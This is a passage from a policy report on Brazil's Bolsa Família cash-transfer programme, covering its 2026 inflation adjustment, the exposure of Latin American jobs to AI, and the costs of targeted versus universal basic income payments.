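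It also did nothing to reverse the increase. The R$600 minimum was meant to last five months, but both main candidates had promised to keep it, and it became permanent. A president can fairly easily raise a transfer for a few months, but ending the increase cuts the incomes of many voters. Brazil had already learned this from the Emergency Aid, whose R$600 payment became the figure everyone aimed for.

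After that, the amount did not change for three and a half years. The 2023 law forbids the government to reduce the payments but does not require it to raise them. Under the Câmara dos Deputados text, the government "may" correct them at intervals of no more than 24 months. Lula let the 24 months pass without an increase. If prices rose evenly, by September 2026 a family on the minimum had received about R$1,900 less than it would have with monthly adjustments for inflation.

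### The 15% rise of September 2026

On 17 September 2026, 17 days before the first round of the presidential election, Lula announced a 15.04% increase in Bolsa Família, equal to the rise in consumer prices between March 2023 and August 2026. The minimum payment rose from R$600 to R$691, according to Crítica's *Gilmar Mendes valida reajuste do Bolsa Família* (2026). The first higher payments were due on 19 October, six days before the second round. The announced cost was R$5.8 billion in 2026 and R$22.7 billion in each of the next two years.

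Opponents quickly challenged the decree. Renan Santos, a rival candidate, asked the electoral court to suspend it as an attempt to buy votes, and prosecutors attached to the federal audit court also wanted it suspended. Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula's main rival, was more careful, probably because few candidates want to be known for taking R$91 a month from poor families. When Zé Trovão, a congressman on his side, brought a challenge, Flávio said he had not authorised it.

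On 18 September, without waiting for the electoral court, the government's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to confirm that the decree was legal, and Mendes did so the same day. The government must have filed this petition in writ 7.300, the basic income case, because its lawyers and Mendes both refer to an order already given in the same proceedings, and the case history in Bahia Notícias' *Gilmar Mendes reabre processo no STF para validar reajuste do Bolsa Família* matches that case. Feitosa (2026), in *Gilmar Mendes valida reajuste do Bolsa Família feito por Lula*, describes the request as an action filed that day, which might suggest a new case.

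According to Bahia Notícias, the judgment in that case became final in March 2023, and the court closed the file that month, reopened it in November after a new petition, and closed it again in August 2024. On 16 September 2026, the day before Lula's announcement, the public defender's office asked the court to consider whether inflation had made an update necessary. The court's president sent the request to Mendes because he had handled the case before. The government then replied to the defender, citing its new decree.

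O Dia's *Campanha de Flávio acusa Lula de blindar reajuste do Bolsa Família* (2026) reports that Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign called this a manoeuvre to shield the increase. The timing makes the suspicion understandable, but the defender's office is independent of the government and had been pursuing the same case since 2020. Its request could have been a coincidence, but it helped the government by letting it put its decree before a justice who had already ruled in the programme's favour. The electoral challenge had gone to André Mendonça, a justice appointed by Jair Bolsonaro, and the government feared losing.

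Mendes gave three main reasons, which Feitosa quotes. The decree created no new benefit and did not widen eligibility. It used an official price index, so recipients got no real increase. And the 2023 law provides for periodic updates, which help the government keep complying with the court's 2021 order.

This distinguishes 2026 from 2022, when the government raised the minimum benefit by half, admitted more families and created new payments. But the complaint about timing remains, because the law would have allowed the same correction a year earlier, when no election was near, and families would have been better off. If Congress made the adjustment automatic on a fixed date each year, presidents could not withhold it or time it for an election.

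None of the challenges stopped the higher payments, and Lula won re-election in October. The result does not show that the increase won him the election. Bolsonaro lost in 2022 despite a much larger increase.

### Why no government went further

Cost is the usual explanation for why Brazil never carried out its basic income law, and it is a large part of the reason. Congress approved R$156.6 billion for Bolsa Família's payments in the 2026 budget. Divided equally among all residents, that would be about R$61 a month each, far too little to cover food, education and health. A sufficient payment would therefore need new taxes or deep cuts elsewhere, and no president has proposed either to fund it.

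But cost does not explain why governments never made even a small start. They could have set a low amount and promised to raise it, or begun with every child under six, regardless of income, at a fraction of the full scheme's cost. The law also required budget plans to show how the payment would grow. A government that wanted a basic income but could not yet afford it would at least have published that schedule.

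The law was easy to ignore because it sets no amount, no deadline after the first stage, and no penalty for inaction. A more specific law might have given the public defender a much stronger case, but it might never have passed. Suplicy's 1991 bill specified amounts and dates, and the lower house let it die. The vague wording is probably more a sign of weak support than a separate cause of failure.

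The best argument for the governments' choice is that poor people needed the money more. The 2026 increase gives each recipient family about R$100 more a month. Dividing the same R$22.7 billion among everybody would have given each person, including those on high salaries, about R$9 a month. Until 2021, more than a million families who qualified for Bolsa Família were waiting to join, so even the first stage was incomplete, and it would have been hard to defend paying office workers before them.

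That argument depends on a fixed budget, and Suplicy's supporters could reply that a universal payment would attract more money over time, as Mexico's pension did. But in Brazil nobody organised to demand a universal payment. Pensioners know what they stand to lose, but nobody has received the citizen's basic income, and most people who would benefit have probably never heard of it. Trade unions had wages and pensions to defend, and the Workers' Party already had a popular programme. For years the campaign depended heavily on Suplicy himself.

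The 2004 budget report adopted his view of Bolsa Família as a first stage, and two later laws repeated it. Some changes to the programme support this view. It grew from about 6.5 million families at the end of 2004 to 19 million in 2026, and it now calculates part of the benefit per person. But it has also become more targeted, because the income limit has not kept up with inflation and officials check incomes more closely than they used to. The view is also less convincing because no government has said what the second stage would be.

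A president could begin a second stage without a new law. Law 10.835 still lets the executive set an amount, and the 2023 law lets it raise Bolsa Família's income limit by decree, though either step would need money in the budget. If AI displaced large numbers of salaried workers, they might become the organised supporters that the basic income has never had. Until then, a dismissed clerk would have little chance of enforcing the legal right to a basic income, because the Supreme Court has ordered payment only for people in poverty.

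## Who AI could displace and whether present programmes would reach them

*FMI alerta para ‘tsunami da inteligência artificial’ sobre 40% dos empregos* (Neves, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned of an AI "tsunami" affecting 40% of the world's jobs. IMF economists had already published a figure of about 40% in 2024, which covered every job that AI could affect, including those where it might make the worker more productive.

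Figures like this measure AI exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, and do not forecast job losses. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of AI and the returns to schooling and experience, uses one of the best-known exposure indices and stresses that its scores do not show whether AI replaces workers or helps them. Exposure scores are still useful for comparing the people whose work might change with those whom cash transfers reach now.

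### How researchers score a job

The first detailed estimates for the region came from *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta 2024), a paper from the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank. It relied on scores that ILO researchers had produced the year before by asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to rate 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations. Scores ran from 0, for tasks AI could not do, to 1, for tasks it could do without human help.

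The method then sorts occupations by their average score and how much the scores vary between tasks. An occupation has "automation potential" if the average is above 0.6 and stays above 0.5 after subtracting one standard deviation, so AI could do nearly all of its tasks. It has "augmentation potential" if the average is below 0.4 but adding one standard deviation brings it above 0.6. In those jobs, AI could do a few tasks well while a person did the rest. Exposed occupations in between go into a category called "the big unknown".

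Depending on the country, 26–38% of jobs were exposed to AI. Only 2–5% had automation potential, 8–14% had augmentation potential, and 14–21% were in the "big unknown" category, where either outcome is possible.

These figures probably understate what AI can do now, because they are based on GPT-4's 2023 estimates of what models like it could do. Gmyrek and colleagues noted that jobs in the "big unknown" category could move towards automation if developers built agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Companies now use such agents widely. If the whole category moved, the share of jobs with automation potential would rise from 2–5% to roughly 16–26%. Some of those jobs will surely change without disappearing, so the higher range is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

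The share of jobs counted as exposed to AI depends just as much on the threshold used. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, cite a study of Chile, Mexico and Peru in which about three-quarters of jobs were exposed if AI could affect at least 10% of their tasks. With a 40% threshold, the share dropped to 6–20%.

The ranking of occupations is more reliable than the totals. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) built a British index nine times, each time with a different AI model as the rater. Managers, professionals and clerical workers ranked an average of 37 percentile points higher than people in manual, sales and service jobs, and the gap was at least 31 points with every model.

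A newer ILO index draws on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, a survey of 1,640 workers, and checks by experts. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) applied it in *Disruption without Dividend?* and found about 32% of jobs exposed in high-income countries and 15% in low-income ones. They also found that among people with the same job title, those in developing countries spent less time on analytical tasks, so the standard scores probably overstate how much of their work AI could take over.

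Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison between Chile and the United States in *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America* and found broadly similar tasks. But Chile is one of the region's richest countries, so both results may be right. The scores therefore have errors in both directions, and it is unclear which is larger. The difference in tasks is probably small for a call centre that answers customers of a US company.

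### Who holds the exposed jobs

Ciaschi and colleagues matched four exposure indices to household surveys from 14 Latin American countries. The table shows two of them. The technical index uses the GPT-4 scores. The replacement index, called GENOE, also uses ratings generated by AI models, but these take into account whether laws, ethics and public opinion would allow a machine to take over the job. Both indices run from 0 to 1 but measure different things, so only comparisons within a column make sense.

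| Group | Technical index | Replacement index |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Men | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Formal workers | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Informal workers | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Poorest fifth of households | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Middle fifth | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Richest fifth | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Banking, finance and professional services | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Public administration | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Construction | 0.16 | 0.21 |
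| General office clerks | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Customer service clerks | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Cleaners | 0.11 | 0.27 |

Women and formal workers score higher on both the technical index and the replacement index. Exposure on the technical index rises steadily from the poorest fifth to the richest, while scores on the replacement index hardly differ by income and are highest in the middle. Both indices rise with schooling up to about 13 years, after which the technical index keeps rising and the replacement index falls. A lawyer may have many tasks that AI can do and still keep the job because the law requires a lawyer or clients want one, a protection that office clerks rarely have.

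On a third index, exposure to AI peaks at age 27 for both sexes. Egana-delSol and Bravo-Ortega (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Transformations in Latin America*, also found that exposure rises with education and is higher for younger workers and for women with strong computing and management skills.

The contrasts are sharper for the small group of jobs with automation potential. In Colombia, Gmyrek and colleagues put 5.5% of women's jobs and 1.6% of men's in that group, and 3.9% of urban jobs and 0.8% of rural ones. Across the region, the typical holder was a young urban woman with at least a secondary education, a formal contract and an income above the poverty line.

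Low wages may delay the losses, because an employer saves less by replacing a low-paid Brazilian clerk than by replacing a better-paid American one. But most of these workers already use a computer, so a lack of technology offers them little protection. Gmyrek and colleagues (2026) found that even in poor countries, people in jobs open to automation usually have internet access, while many of those whom AI could help do not. They warn that job losses could therefore come before productivity gains, and that clerical work, which has long given women a way into good jobs, may shrink before poorer countries have much of it.

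### Job losses measured so far

Research on Latin America has mostly estimated exposure to AI, so the best evidence of actual job losses comes from the United States. In a 2025 study summarised by Gmyrek and colleagues, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed ones, while pay hardly changed. The comparison allowed for conditions at each firm, so declines at particular companies do not explain the employment gap.

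Studies of online work agree that demand for tasks AI can do fell after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. In one study, advertisements for tasks such as writing and coding fell by 21% relative to those for manual work. In another, demand for translators and writers fell sharply. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found that the average exposure to AI of work in US job advertisements has fallen, mainly in occupations that were highly exposed at the start.

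This is good evidence that AI has reduced hiring for some kinds of work, but weak evidence about the total number of jobs lost. The 13% is a gap between two groups, and part of it could come from growth in the less exposed group. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. Change is probably faster on freelance platforms than in the wider job market, since a client can stop ordering translations without dismissing anyone. But much of the data predates the most capable agents, so the effects could be larger by now.

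AI that helps workers can also let a company employ fewer of them. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite a field study in which an AI assistant made customer support agents 15% more productive on average, with the largest gains for beginners. With that gain, a company with a fixed number of calls to answer could handle them with 13% fewer agents.

Foreign AI may affect Latin America first through its call centres. Customer service clerks make up 5.2% of workers in the Dominican Republic and 3.1% in Costa Rica, compared with a regional average of 1.9%. Many of them work for US companies, which could automate the calls without any local employer adopting AI. Robots in the US had a similar effect on Mexican exporters.

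If employers mostly stop hiring beginners, as the US evidence suggests, existing support would miss many of the people affected. Someone who has never had a formal job cannot claim unemployment insurance, and a 23-year-old who lives with working parents would usually fail Bolsa Família's income test.

### Whether exposed workers are on the registers

Most people in highly exposed jobs are outside Bolsa Família. Vale and Soares found that formal employees made up only 13% of the programme's recipients in the labour force. The poverty line researchers use for the regional comparison, $6.85 a day, is also roughly three times the programme's entry limit, so a worker just above that line is far from qualifying.

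Some exposed workers may still be on the Cadastro Único, because families with incomes of up to half the minimum wage per person can register to get other benefits, such as cheaper electricity. A receptionist who earns the minimum wage and supports three people might be on it, but a bank clerk with a working partner probably would not be.

The number of displaced workers alone might not overwhelm Bolsa Família. Clerical workers are 8.4% of Brazil's workforce of roughly 100 million. If half of them lost their jobs over two years, that would be about 175,000 people a month, less than half the number of families the programme admitted in June 2026. But Bolsa Família would turn most of them away, at least at first, because their household income would be too high.

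Ciaschi and colleagues used surveys from seven countries to simulate what would happen to earnings if AI displaced 10% of workers. If all the displaced workers became unemployed, average labour income would fall by 11.5%, and the share of workers earning less than the poverty line would rise from 9.8% to 19.9%. If they all found informal work, average labour income would fall by less than 3%, and the share below the line would rise only to 10.9%.

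The first result is almost automatic, because anyone without a wage counts as below the line even if their partner earns well. The second implies that displaced workers would lose roughly a quarter of their pay, but many would still earn too much to qualify for Bolsa Família.

The simulation also spreads job losses widely because its index varies little between occupations. A general office clerk is only about 1.2 times as likely to lose a job as a cleaner, and a street seller is about as likely to lose one as a business professional. Ciaschi and colleagues report similar results when only workers in the most exposed occupations lose jobs, though losses limited to formal office workers would presumably affect fewer families who are already poor.

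Informal work may not absorb 10% of the workforce at current rates of pay. In a model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, AI that replaces formal workers pushes people into informal jobs, while AI that makes formal workers more useful creates formal jobs. Which of these happens depends on how easily employers can substitute AI for formal workers. The model also implies that the prices of informal goods and services fall when more people sell them. Former clerks who start driving or selling food for a living would then reduce the earnings of people who already do that work, some of whom receive Bolsa Família. The programme is well placed to help these recipients, but it would not help most of the clerks.

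### How accurately governments find the poor

Targeted transfers miss many of the people they are meant to reach. The share they miss is called exclusion error. In *Have Cash Transfers Succeeded in Reaching the Poor in Latin America and the Caribbean?* (2015), Marcos Robles, Marcela Rubio and Marco Stampini estimated from household surveys that conditional transfers reached only about half of extremely poor people in families with children, and that about 39% of recipients were not poor. Some of the apparent errors come from the surveys, since people often forget to report a benefit or understate their income.

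Paying people who should not qualify is called inclusion error. In Brazil, some of these errors occur because families hide informal earnings. Out-of-date records cause both inclusion and exclusion errors. Families must report changes in income, but many wait until the two-year deadline to update their details, so the government may keep paying families whose incomes have recovered and miss those that have just become poor.

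Brazil's one-person registrations show how quickly people respond to benefit rules. After the family minimum began in late 2021, the number of recipients registered as living alone rose from roughly two million to nearly six million in about a year. Some did live alone and had been missing out, but the increase was far too fast to be explained by changes in how Brazilians live. The government has since removed many of these registrations.

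Checks on people who register alone can also exclude some who qualify, because municipalities sometimes lack the staff for home interviews. In July 2026 the public defender's office agreed with the government to stop people losing benefits because the state failed to visit them, as Souza and Cockell (2026) report in a legal news column, *STJ julga indenização em ação contra Xuxa por direitos autorais*. Until July 2027, a missing visit will not block a registration, although visits are still compulsory for new entrants. A young office worker who lives alone and loses a job would be a new entrant and would also belong to the group that officials check most closely.

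### The Peruvian simulation

*Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) uses Peruvian data to examine whether targeted payments with errors this large are still better than paying everyone. It compares the two on the same budget of about $274 million a year, an amount based on Juntos, Peru's conditional cash transfer.

Unlike Brazil, Peru selects families with a proxy means test, which predicts how well off they are from things an official can see, such as appliances and building materials. Hanna and Olken randomly split a 2010–11 survey of 46,305 households in half. They used one half to work out how 72 such characteristics predicted spending per person. They then predicted the spending of households in the other half, simulated payments to those below a cut-off, and compared the predictions with the households' actual spending. About 28% of households were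 poor.

A low cut-off gives a few households a large payment, while a high one gives many households a small payment. With no cut-off, the scheme becomes a universal basic income. To find the best choice, Hanna and Olken added up the wellbeing of all households with a standard formula:

U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

Here yᵢ is a household's income per person, bᵢ is its benefit per person, and ρ sets how much more extra money is worth to poorer people. They set ρ to 3, so an extra sol is worth eight times as much to someone with half the income. Values of 1 and 5 led to similar conclusions.

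The best scheme paid only about 18% of the population. The last two rows of the table follow from their figures.

| | Best targeted scheme | Universal payment |
|---|---|---|
| Population paid | About 18% | 100% |
| Poor who receive nothing | 52.4% | 0% |
| Non-poor who are paid | 6.4% | 100% |
| Share of the money that goes to the poor | About 74% | About 28% |
| Payment per recipient, with the universal payment as 1 | About 5.5 | 1 |

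The best scheme misses more than half of the poor. A higher cut-off would reach more of them, but it would also admit many better-off families, and every family would get less. In Peru and Indonesia, which Hanna and Olken also studied, reaching 80% of the intended recipients would mean paying 22–31% of everyone else. Abolishing the test would save very little, since Peru's targeting costs only 1.7% of the transfer budget.

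The result depends on the budget staying the same. Hanna and Olken acknowledge that voters may agree to spend more on a payment they all receive, as Mexico's pension suggests. Peru had about 30 million people at the time, so the universal payment would have been only about $9 per person a year.

The simulation also treats incomes as fixed. Hanna and Olken warn that real errors may be larger because incomes change between surveys, which Peru carried out every three years, but they do not calculate by how much. A simple extension of their figures gives a rough estimate. If a tenth of the non-poor suddenly lost their incomes, the poor would make up 35% of the population instead of 28%. The newly poor would still have the same refrigerators and floors, so their scores would not change, and at most about 6% of them would receive anything. The exclusion error for all poor people would rise from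 52% to about 61%.

Universal payments would reach all the newly poor at once, but $9 a year would do almost nothing for them. The targeted scheme would still send about three-quarters of its money to poor people. Rapid changes in income are therefore a reason to favour universal payments, but on so small a budget they are a better reason to retest people quickly.

Brazil has an advantage in reaching displaced workers because it asks people about their income instead of predicting it from their possessions. A dismissed worker can report the loss, and officials can confirm that the formal job has ended. Letting people apply also makes targeting more accurate. In an Indonesian experiment that Hanna and Olken describe, recipients who had to apply in person were about 20% poorer than those whom officials enrolled automatically, because better-off families rarely applied.

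### A call-centre worker loses her job

A hypothetical call-centre worker in Recife earns R$2,000 a month. She lives with her partner, who has no paid work, and their children, aged four and nine. The family's income is R$500 per person, more than twice Bolsa Família's limit, and they have never registered. After three years, the company replaces her with an AI system and dismisses her without cause.

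Within days she can collect R$10,064, about five months' wages, made up of R$5,760 from her severance account, a R$2,304 fine paid by her employer and one month's notice pay. This leaves out interest and smaller entitlements. Her unemployment insurance starts after a month and lasts for five payments. At her wage, each payment would be 80% of earnings, or R$1,600, but payments can't be lower than the minimum wage, so she receives R$1,621.

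The Cadastro Único counts unemployment insurance as income, so while the insurance lasts, the family has R$405 per person and does not qualify for Bolsa Família. In the seventh month the family has no income and can apply. The table is based on an assumed two-month wait for the first payment, though a tight budget could make the wait longer. For comparison, it includes the clerk from the earlier examples, who earned R$4,863, receives the 2025 maximum in insurance, and has one child and a partner without paid work.

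| Month after dismissal | Monthly support | Call-centre worker | Replacement rate | Clerk's replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; severance money arrives | R$0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2–6 | Unemployment insurance | R$1,621 | 81% | 50% |
| 7–8 | None, while the application is pending | R$0 | 0% | 0% |
| 9 onwards | Bolsa Família | R$922 | 46% | 15% |

Over the first year, her severance money, insurance and four months of Bolsa Família come to R$21,857, or 91% of her old wage. In the second year the family has only Bolsa Família, which comes to 46% of that wage. The first-year figure assumes that she makes the severance money last, but Gerard and Naritomi found that many dismissed workers do not.

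A worker with only ten months in the job would collect R$4,240 and have no right to unemployment insurance, so her family would depend on Bolsa Família almost from the start. Call centres often lose staff quickly, so this could be common.

The partner's income matters even more. If the partner already earned the minimum wage, the family would have R$405 per person after the insurance ended. It would get nothing from Bolsa Família, although its income had fallen by 55%. Even R$900 a month from casual work would put the family over the entry limit.

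The outcome can also depend on when she finds other work. Suppose she earns R$1,000 a month from informal cleaning, which gives the family R$250 per person. If she starts before the family joins Bolsa Família and declares the income, the application fails and the family lives on R$1,000 a month. If she starts after it joins, the protection rule lets the family keep half the benefit for 18 months, bringing its monthly income to R$1,461. The family would therefore be R$461 a month better off during that period if she waited for the first payment before starting work instead of taking the first job she could find.

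## What targeted and universal payments would cost

Brazil will spend about R$178.5 billion on Bolsa Família in 2027 if Congress funds the increase that took effect in October, according to Bahia Notícias. The government's August budget proposal included R$155.8 billion for the program, and the increase adds R$22.7 billion. *Bolsa Família não terá reajuste previsto no Orçamento de 2027* (Máximo, 2026) gives R$157.1 billion for the same proposal, probably because that figure includes administrative costs.

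The table compares this with other federal spending. It draws on CONOF's *Raio X Projeto de Lei Orçamentária Anual* (2026), the lower house budget advisers' summary of the budget proposal, which assumes a GDP of R$14.78 trillion.

| Item | 2027 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Social security benefits, mainly pensions | R$1,218.7 billion | 8.2% |
| Interest on federal debt | R$1,154.0 billion | 7.8% |
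| Pensions of federal civil servants and the military | R$179.0 billion | 1.2% |
| Bolsa Família, with the increase | R$178.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Benefit for poor elderly and disabled people | R$145.1 billion | 1.0% |
| Unemployment insurance | R$70.7 billion | 0.5% |
| Annual bonus for low-paid formal workers | R$34.0 billion | 0.2% |

The government will spend about as much on retired government employees and their survivors as on 19 million poor families. Adjusted for inflation, Bolsa Família costs roughly 15 times what it did in 2004. But its share of GDP is below the roughly 1.5% that the finance minister, quoted by Peduzzi, gives for the turn of 2023.

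### The gross cost of three expansions

The gross cost of any of these payments is a simple product:

annual cost = number paid × monthly payment × 12

For the present programme, 19.1 million families at an average of R$777 a month come to R$178 billion, which matches the official figure.

Suppose AI displaces 10% of Brazil's roughly 100 million workers, as in the simulation by Ciaschi and colleagues, and half of those displaced end up in families poor enough for Bolsa Família. Adding 5 million families at the average payment would cost R$46.6 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP. Unemployment insurance would cost more at first. If all 10 million displaced workers were formal employees and each drew five payments at the proposed 2027 minimum wage of R$1,741, the payments would total R$87 billion, more than the insurance budget for the whole year.

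A universal payment would cost far more because it would go to all of Brazil's roughly 213 million people. Each real paid per person per month would cost R$2.56 billion a year. A monthly payment of R$218, Bolsa Família's entry limit, would cost R$557 billion a year, or 3.8% of GDP, and would give the dismissed clerk's family of three R$654 a month, 13% of the lost wage. A payment of R$706, the international poverty line that the protection rule uses as a ceiling, would cost R$1.8 trillion a year, or 12% of GDP.

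The third expansion is a universal payment worth half the median wage. If that wage is rounded to R$2,400 a month, each resident would get R$1,200 a month. This would cost R$3.07 trillion a year, or 20.7% of GDP, slightly less than the R$3.21 trillion that all federal taxes and contributions should raise in 2027. The clerk's family would receive R$3,600 a month, or 74% of the lost wage, because the partner and child would be paid too.

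Paying R$1,200 a month only to the 10 million displaced workers would cost R$144 billion a year, or 1% of GDP. This low cost is the strongest financial argument for a targeted scheme, and the argument still holds if AI displaces half the workforce, although the cost would rise to R$720 billion. But the government would have to establish who had lost work to AI and when each person's support should end.

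### From gross to net cost

The net cost subtracts the programmes that a payment replaces and the tax that recovers it from richer recipients:

net cost = gross cost − programmes replaced − tax recovered

Ending Bolsa Família would offset R$178.5 billion of the cost of the R$218 payment, but many poor families would lose money. A recipient living alone would go from R$691 to R$218 a month, and a mother with children aged four and nine from R$922 to R$654. To protect them, the government could keep Bolsa Família as a top-up and reduce each family's benefit by what it received from the universal payment. Roughly 50 million people live in recipient families, so these reductions would save at most R$131 billion.

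The annual bonus for low-paid formal workers is easier to replace because it pays at most one minimum wage a year, less than the R$2,616 the universal payment would provide. But abolishing it would take a constitutional amendment. The benefit for poor elderly and disabled people equals the minimum wage, so replacing it with R$218 a month would cut their income by seven-eighths. With Bolsa Família reduced and the bonus abolished, the R$218 payment would cost a net R$392 billion.

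The amount that higher taxes can recover depends on who pays them. If the richest tenth of Brazilians repaid their full payments through higher taxes, the net cost would fall to R$337 billion. If the richer half did so, it would fall to R$114 billion. The table uses the same method for the larger payment. That payment could also replace the rest of Bolsa Família and R$1,200 of each monthly benefit for poor elderly and disabled people.

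| Expansion | Gross cost | Net cost if the richest tenth repay | Net cost if the richer half repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolsa Família for 5 million more families | R$47 billion (0.3% of GDP) | R$47 billion (0.3%) | R$47 billion (0.3%) |
| R$1,200 for 10 million displaced workers | R$144 billion (1.0%) | R$144 billion (1.0%) | R$144 billion (1.0%) |
| R$218 for every resident | R$557 billion (3.8%) | R$337 billion (2.3%) | R$114 billion (0.8%) |
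| R$1,200 for every resident | R$3,067 billion (20.7%) | R$2,448 billion (16.6%) | R$1,221 billion (8.3%) |

Brazil's income tax could not recover a universal payment from most of the richer half, because they don't pay the tax. A law of November 2025 exempted monthly earnings of up to R$5,000 from January 2026 and reduced the tax on earnings up to R$7,350, so the clerk on R$4,863 would keep the whole payment. The same law set a minimum tax on annual incomes above R$600,000, rising to 10% at R$1.2 million, and began taxing large dividends. It made the tax more progressive but left fewer people from whom the government could recover a universal payment.

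A consumption tax reaches more people, including those with informal earnings. Household consumption is a little under two-thirds of GDP, so raising R$392 billion would mean adding about 4.2 percentage points to the tax on everything households buy. A family of four spending R$2,000 a month would pay R$84 in extra tax and receive R$872. Someone living alone would break even if they spent about R$5,200 a month. Combining an equal payment with a tax that takes the same share of everyone's spending would therefore still redistribute a lot. If exemptions and evasion halved the tax base, the increase would have to be 8.4 points, on top of a new value-added tax that officials expect to be among the world's highest, at about 28%.

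Published estimates are similar. The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* of October 2017 put the average gross cost of a universal payment worth a quarter of median income at about 3.75% of GDP in emerging and developing economies. R$218 is less than a quarter of Brazil's median income per person, so the IMF's design would cost Brazil more than that average. In 2020, ECLAC proposed paying every poor person in the region the full poverty line for six months, which it estimated would cost 2.1% of GDP, or 4.2% for a year. Paying only the poor could cost more than a small payment to everyone because ECLAC's poverty line was much higher than Brazil's R$218.

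In *Uma proposta para a unificação dos benefícios sociais de crianças, jovens e adultos pobres e vulneráveis* (2019), Ipea economists Sergei Soares, Letícia Bartholo and Rafael Osorio proposed a universal child payment designed to need no new money. They would merge Bolsa Família, the annual bonus, the family allowance for formal employees and the income tax deduction for children into a small payment for every child and a larger one for poor children. This would cost less than paying all 213 million residents, but a displaced worker without children would gain little from it.

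### The spending limit, the debt and the 2027 budget

Even a payment that recovered most of its cost through tax would conflict with Brazil's fiscal rules. Since 2023, a law has limited growth in most federal primary spending (spending other than debt payments) to between 0.6% and 2.5% a year after inflation, depending on revenue. The 2027 budget proposal uses the whole limit of R$2,576.5 billion. At the fastest permitted growth, the limit rises by about R$64 billion a year, so making room for R$392 billion would take about six years with no growth in other spending.

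The limit counts what the government pays out and ignores what it recovers, so an equivalent negative income tax would need much less room.

Ministers also cannot find the money by cutting other spending. About 90% of primary spending is mandatory, and much of it rises automatically. The lowest pension, for example, is set by the minimum wage, and the proposed minimum wage is 7.4% higher than in 2026, an increase of twice the expected inflation rate. If the executive cut all its discretionary spending, such as research grants and building projects, it would save R$222 billion, enough to pay each resident R$87 per month.

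Borrowing would be expensive. The 2027 proposal has a small surplus of R$18.6 billion before interest and a deficit of 7.7% of GDP after it. If the government borrowed R$337 billion a year at 12% interest to fund the R$218 payment, each year's borrowing would add R$40 billion to annual interest. After five years, the extra interest would exceed what Bolsa Família costs today. The Emergency Aid cost a similar share of GDP in 2020, but most of that borrowing took place in a single year.

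A separate "golden rule" bars the government from borrowing more than it invests unless an absolute majority of Congress approves. The 2027 proposal exceeds that limit by R$414 billion, and R$10.4 billion of Bolsa Família's funding depends on that approval.

Brazil's Constitution gives states, municipalities and regional funds about half of federal income tax revenue, so the federal government would have to collect about R$200 in additional income tax to keep R$100 for a national payment. It can keep all the revenue from most social contributions, which helps explain why successive governments have relied on them.

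The difficulty of funding even an ordinary inflation adjustment suggests how hard it would be politically to fund larger payments. VEJA reported in September that the adjustment depended on expected savings from spending reviews. On 24 November, Lula signed a package of fiscal measures that should improve the 2027 budget by R$45.1–56.1 billion, according to PB Agora's *Entenda o pacote fiscal que prevê ajuste de até R$ 56 bilhões* (2026). Terra's *Lula sanciona sem vetos projeto de ajuste fiscal de R$ 50 bi* (2026) reports that the package includes cuts to tax breaks, limits on companies' use of tax credits and triggers for holding back spending. Divided equally among residents, the entire budget improvement would pay each person R$18–22 a month.

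The 2027 budget is unfinished. Eduardo Braga, the senator in charge of it, said after the election that it also depended on a constitutional amendment he had not yet seen, according to Senado Federal's *Relator, Braga diz que Orçamento de 2027 depende de novas regras* (2026). A congressional committee has since approved his preliminary report, which keeps money for Bolsa Família, and he hopes for a final vote by 17 December, according to Senado Federal's *Relatório do Orçamento de 2027 mantém aumento de recursos a saúde* (2026).

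Mexico's governments collect about 18% of GDP in taxes, while Brazil's collect about a third. A universal payment costing 3.8% of GDP would therefore take roughly a fifth of Mexico's tax revenue and an eighth of Brazil's. Mexico has more room to raise taxes, since many countries at its income level collect more, but it would have to build the political support and the administration to do so. Brazil already taxes about as heavily as many rich countries. Raising taxes to cover the R$1,200 payment would push its tax revenue above half of GDP, higher than even France's or Denmark's.

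### What the state loses when AI replaces a clerk

These figures all assume that today's tax revenue continues. Social security contributions, which come mainly from payrolls, should bring in R$875 billion in 2027. If the wages subject to these contributions fell by 10%, the government would lose nearly R$88 billion, half the cost of Bolsa Família, while still owing today's pensioners the same amount. Its pension bill would fall as displaced workers built up fewer pension rights, but that would take decades.

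The clerk earning R$4,863 a month pays no income tax, so if the job is eliminated, the state mainly loses contributions of about R$482 a month from the worker and R$973 from the employer, or R$1,455 in total. The employer saves R$5,836 a month in wages and contributions, leaving out smaller charges. How much tax Brazil collects on that money depends on who receives it.

| What happens to the clerk's work | Monthly tax revenue |
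|---|---|
| The clerk keeps the job | R$1,455 |
| Cheap AI adds R$5,000 to a Brazilian company's profit, taxed at the full 34% | R$1,700 |
| The same, but the company pays tax on turnover | Nothing extra |
| A foreign AI service costs R$5,000, and Brazil taxes both the fee and the remaining R$836 of profit | R$1,534 |
| The same, but the fee escapes tax | R$284 |
| A foreign client moves the work to AI abroad | Nothing |

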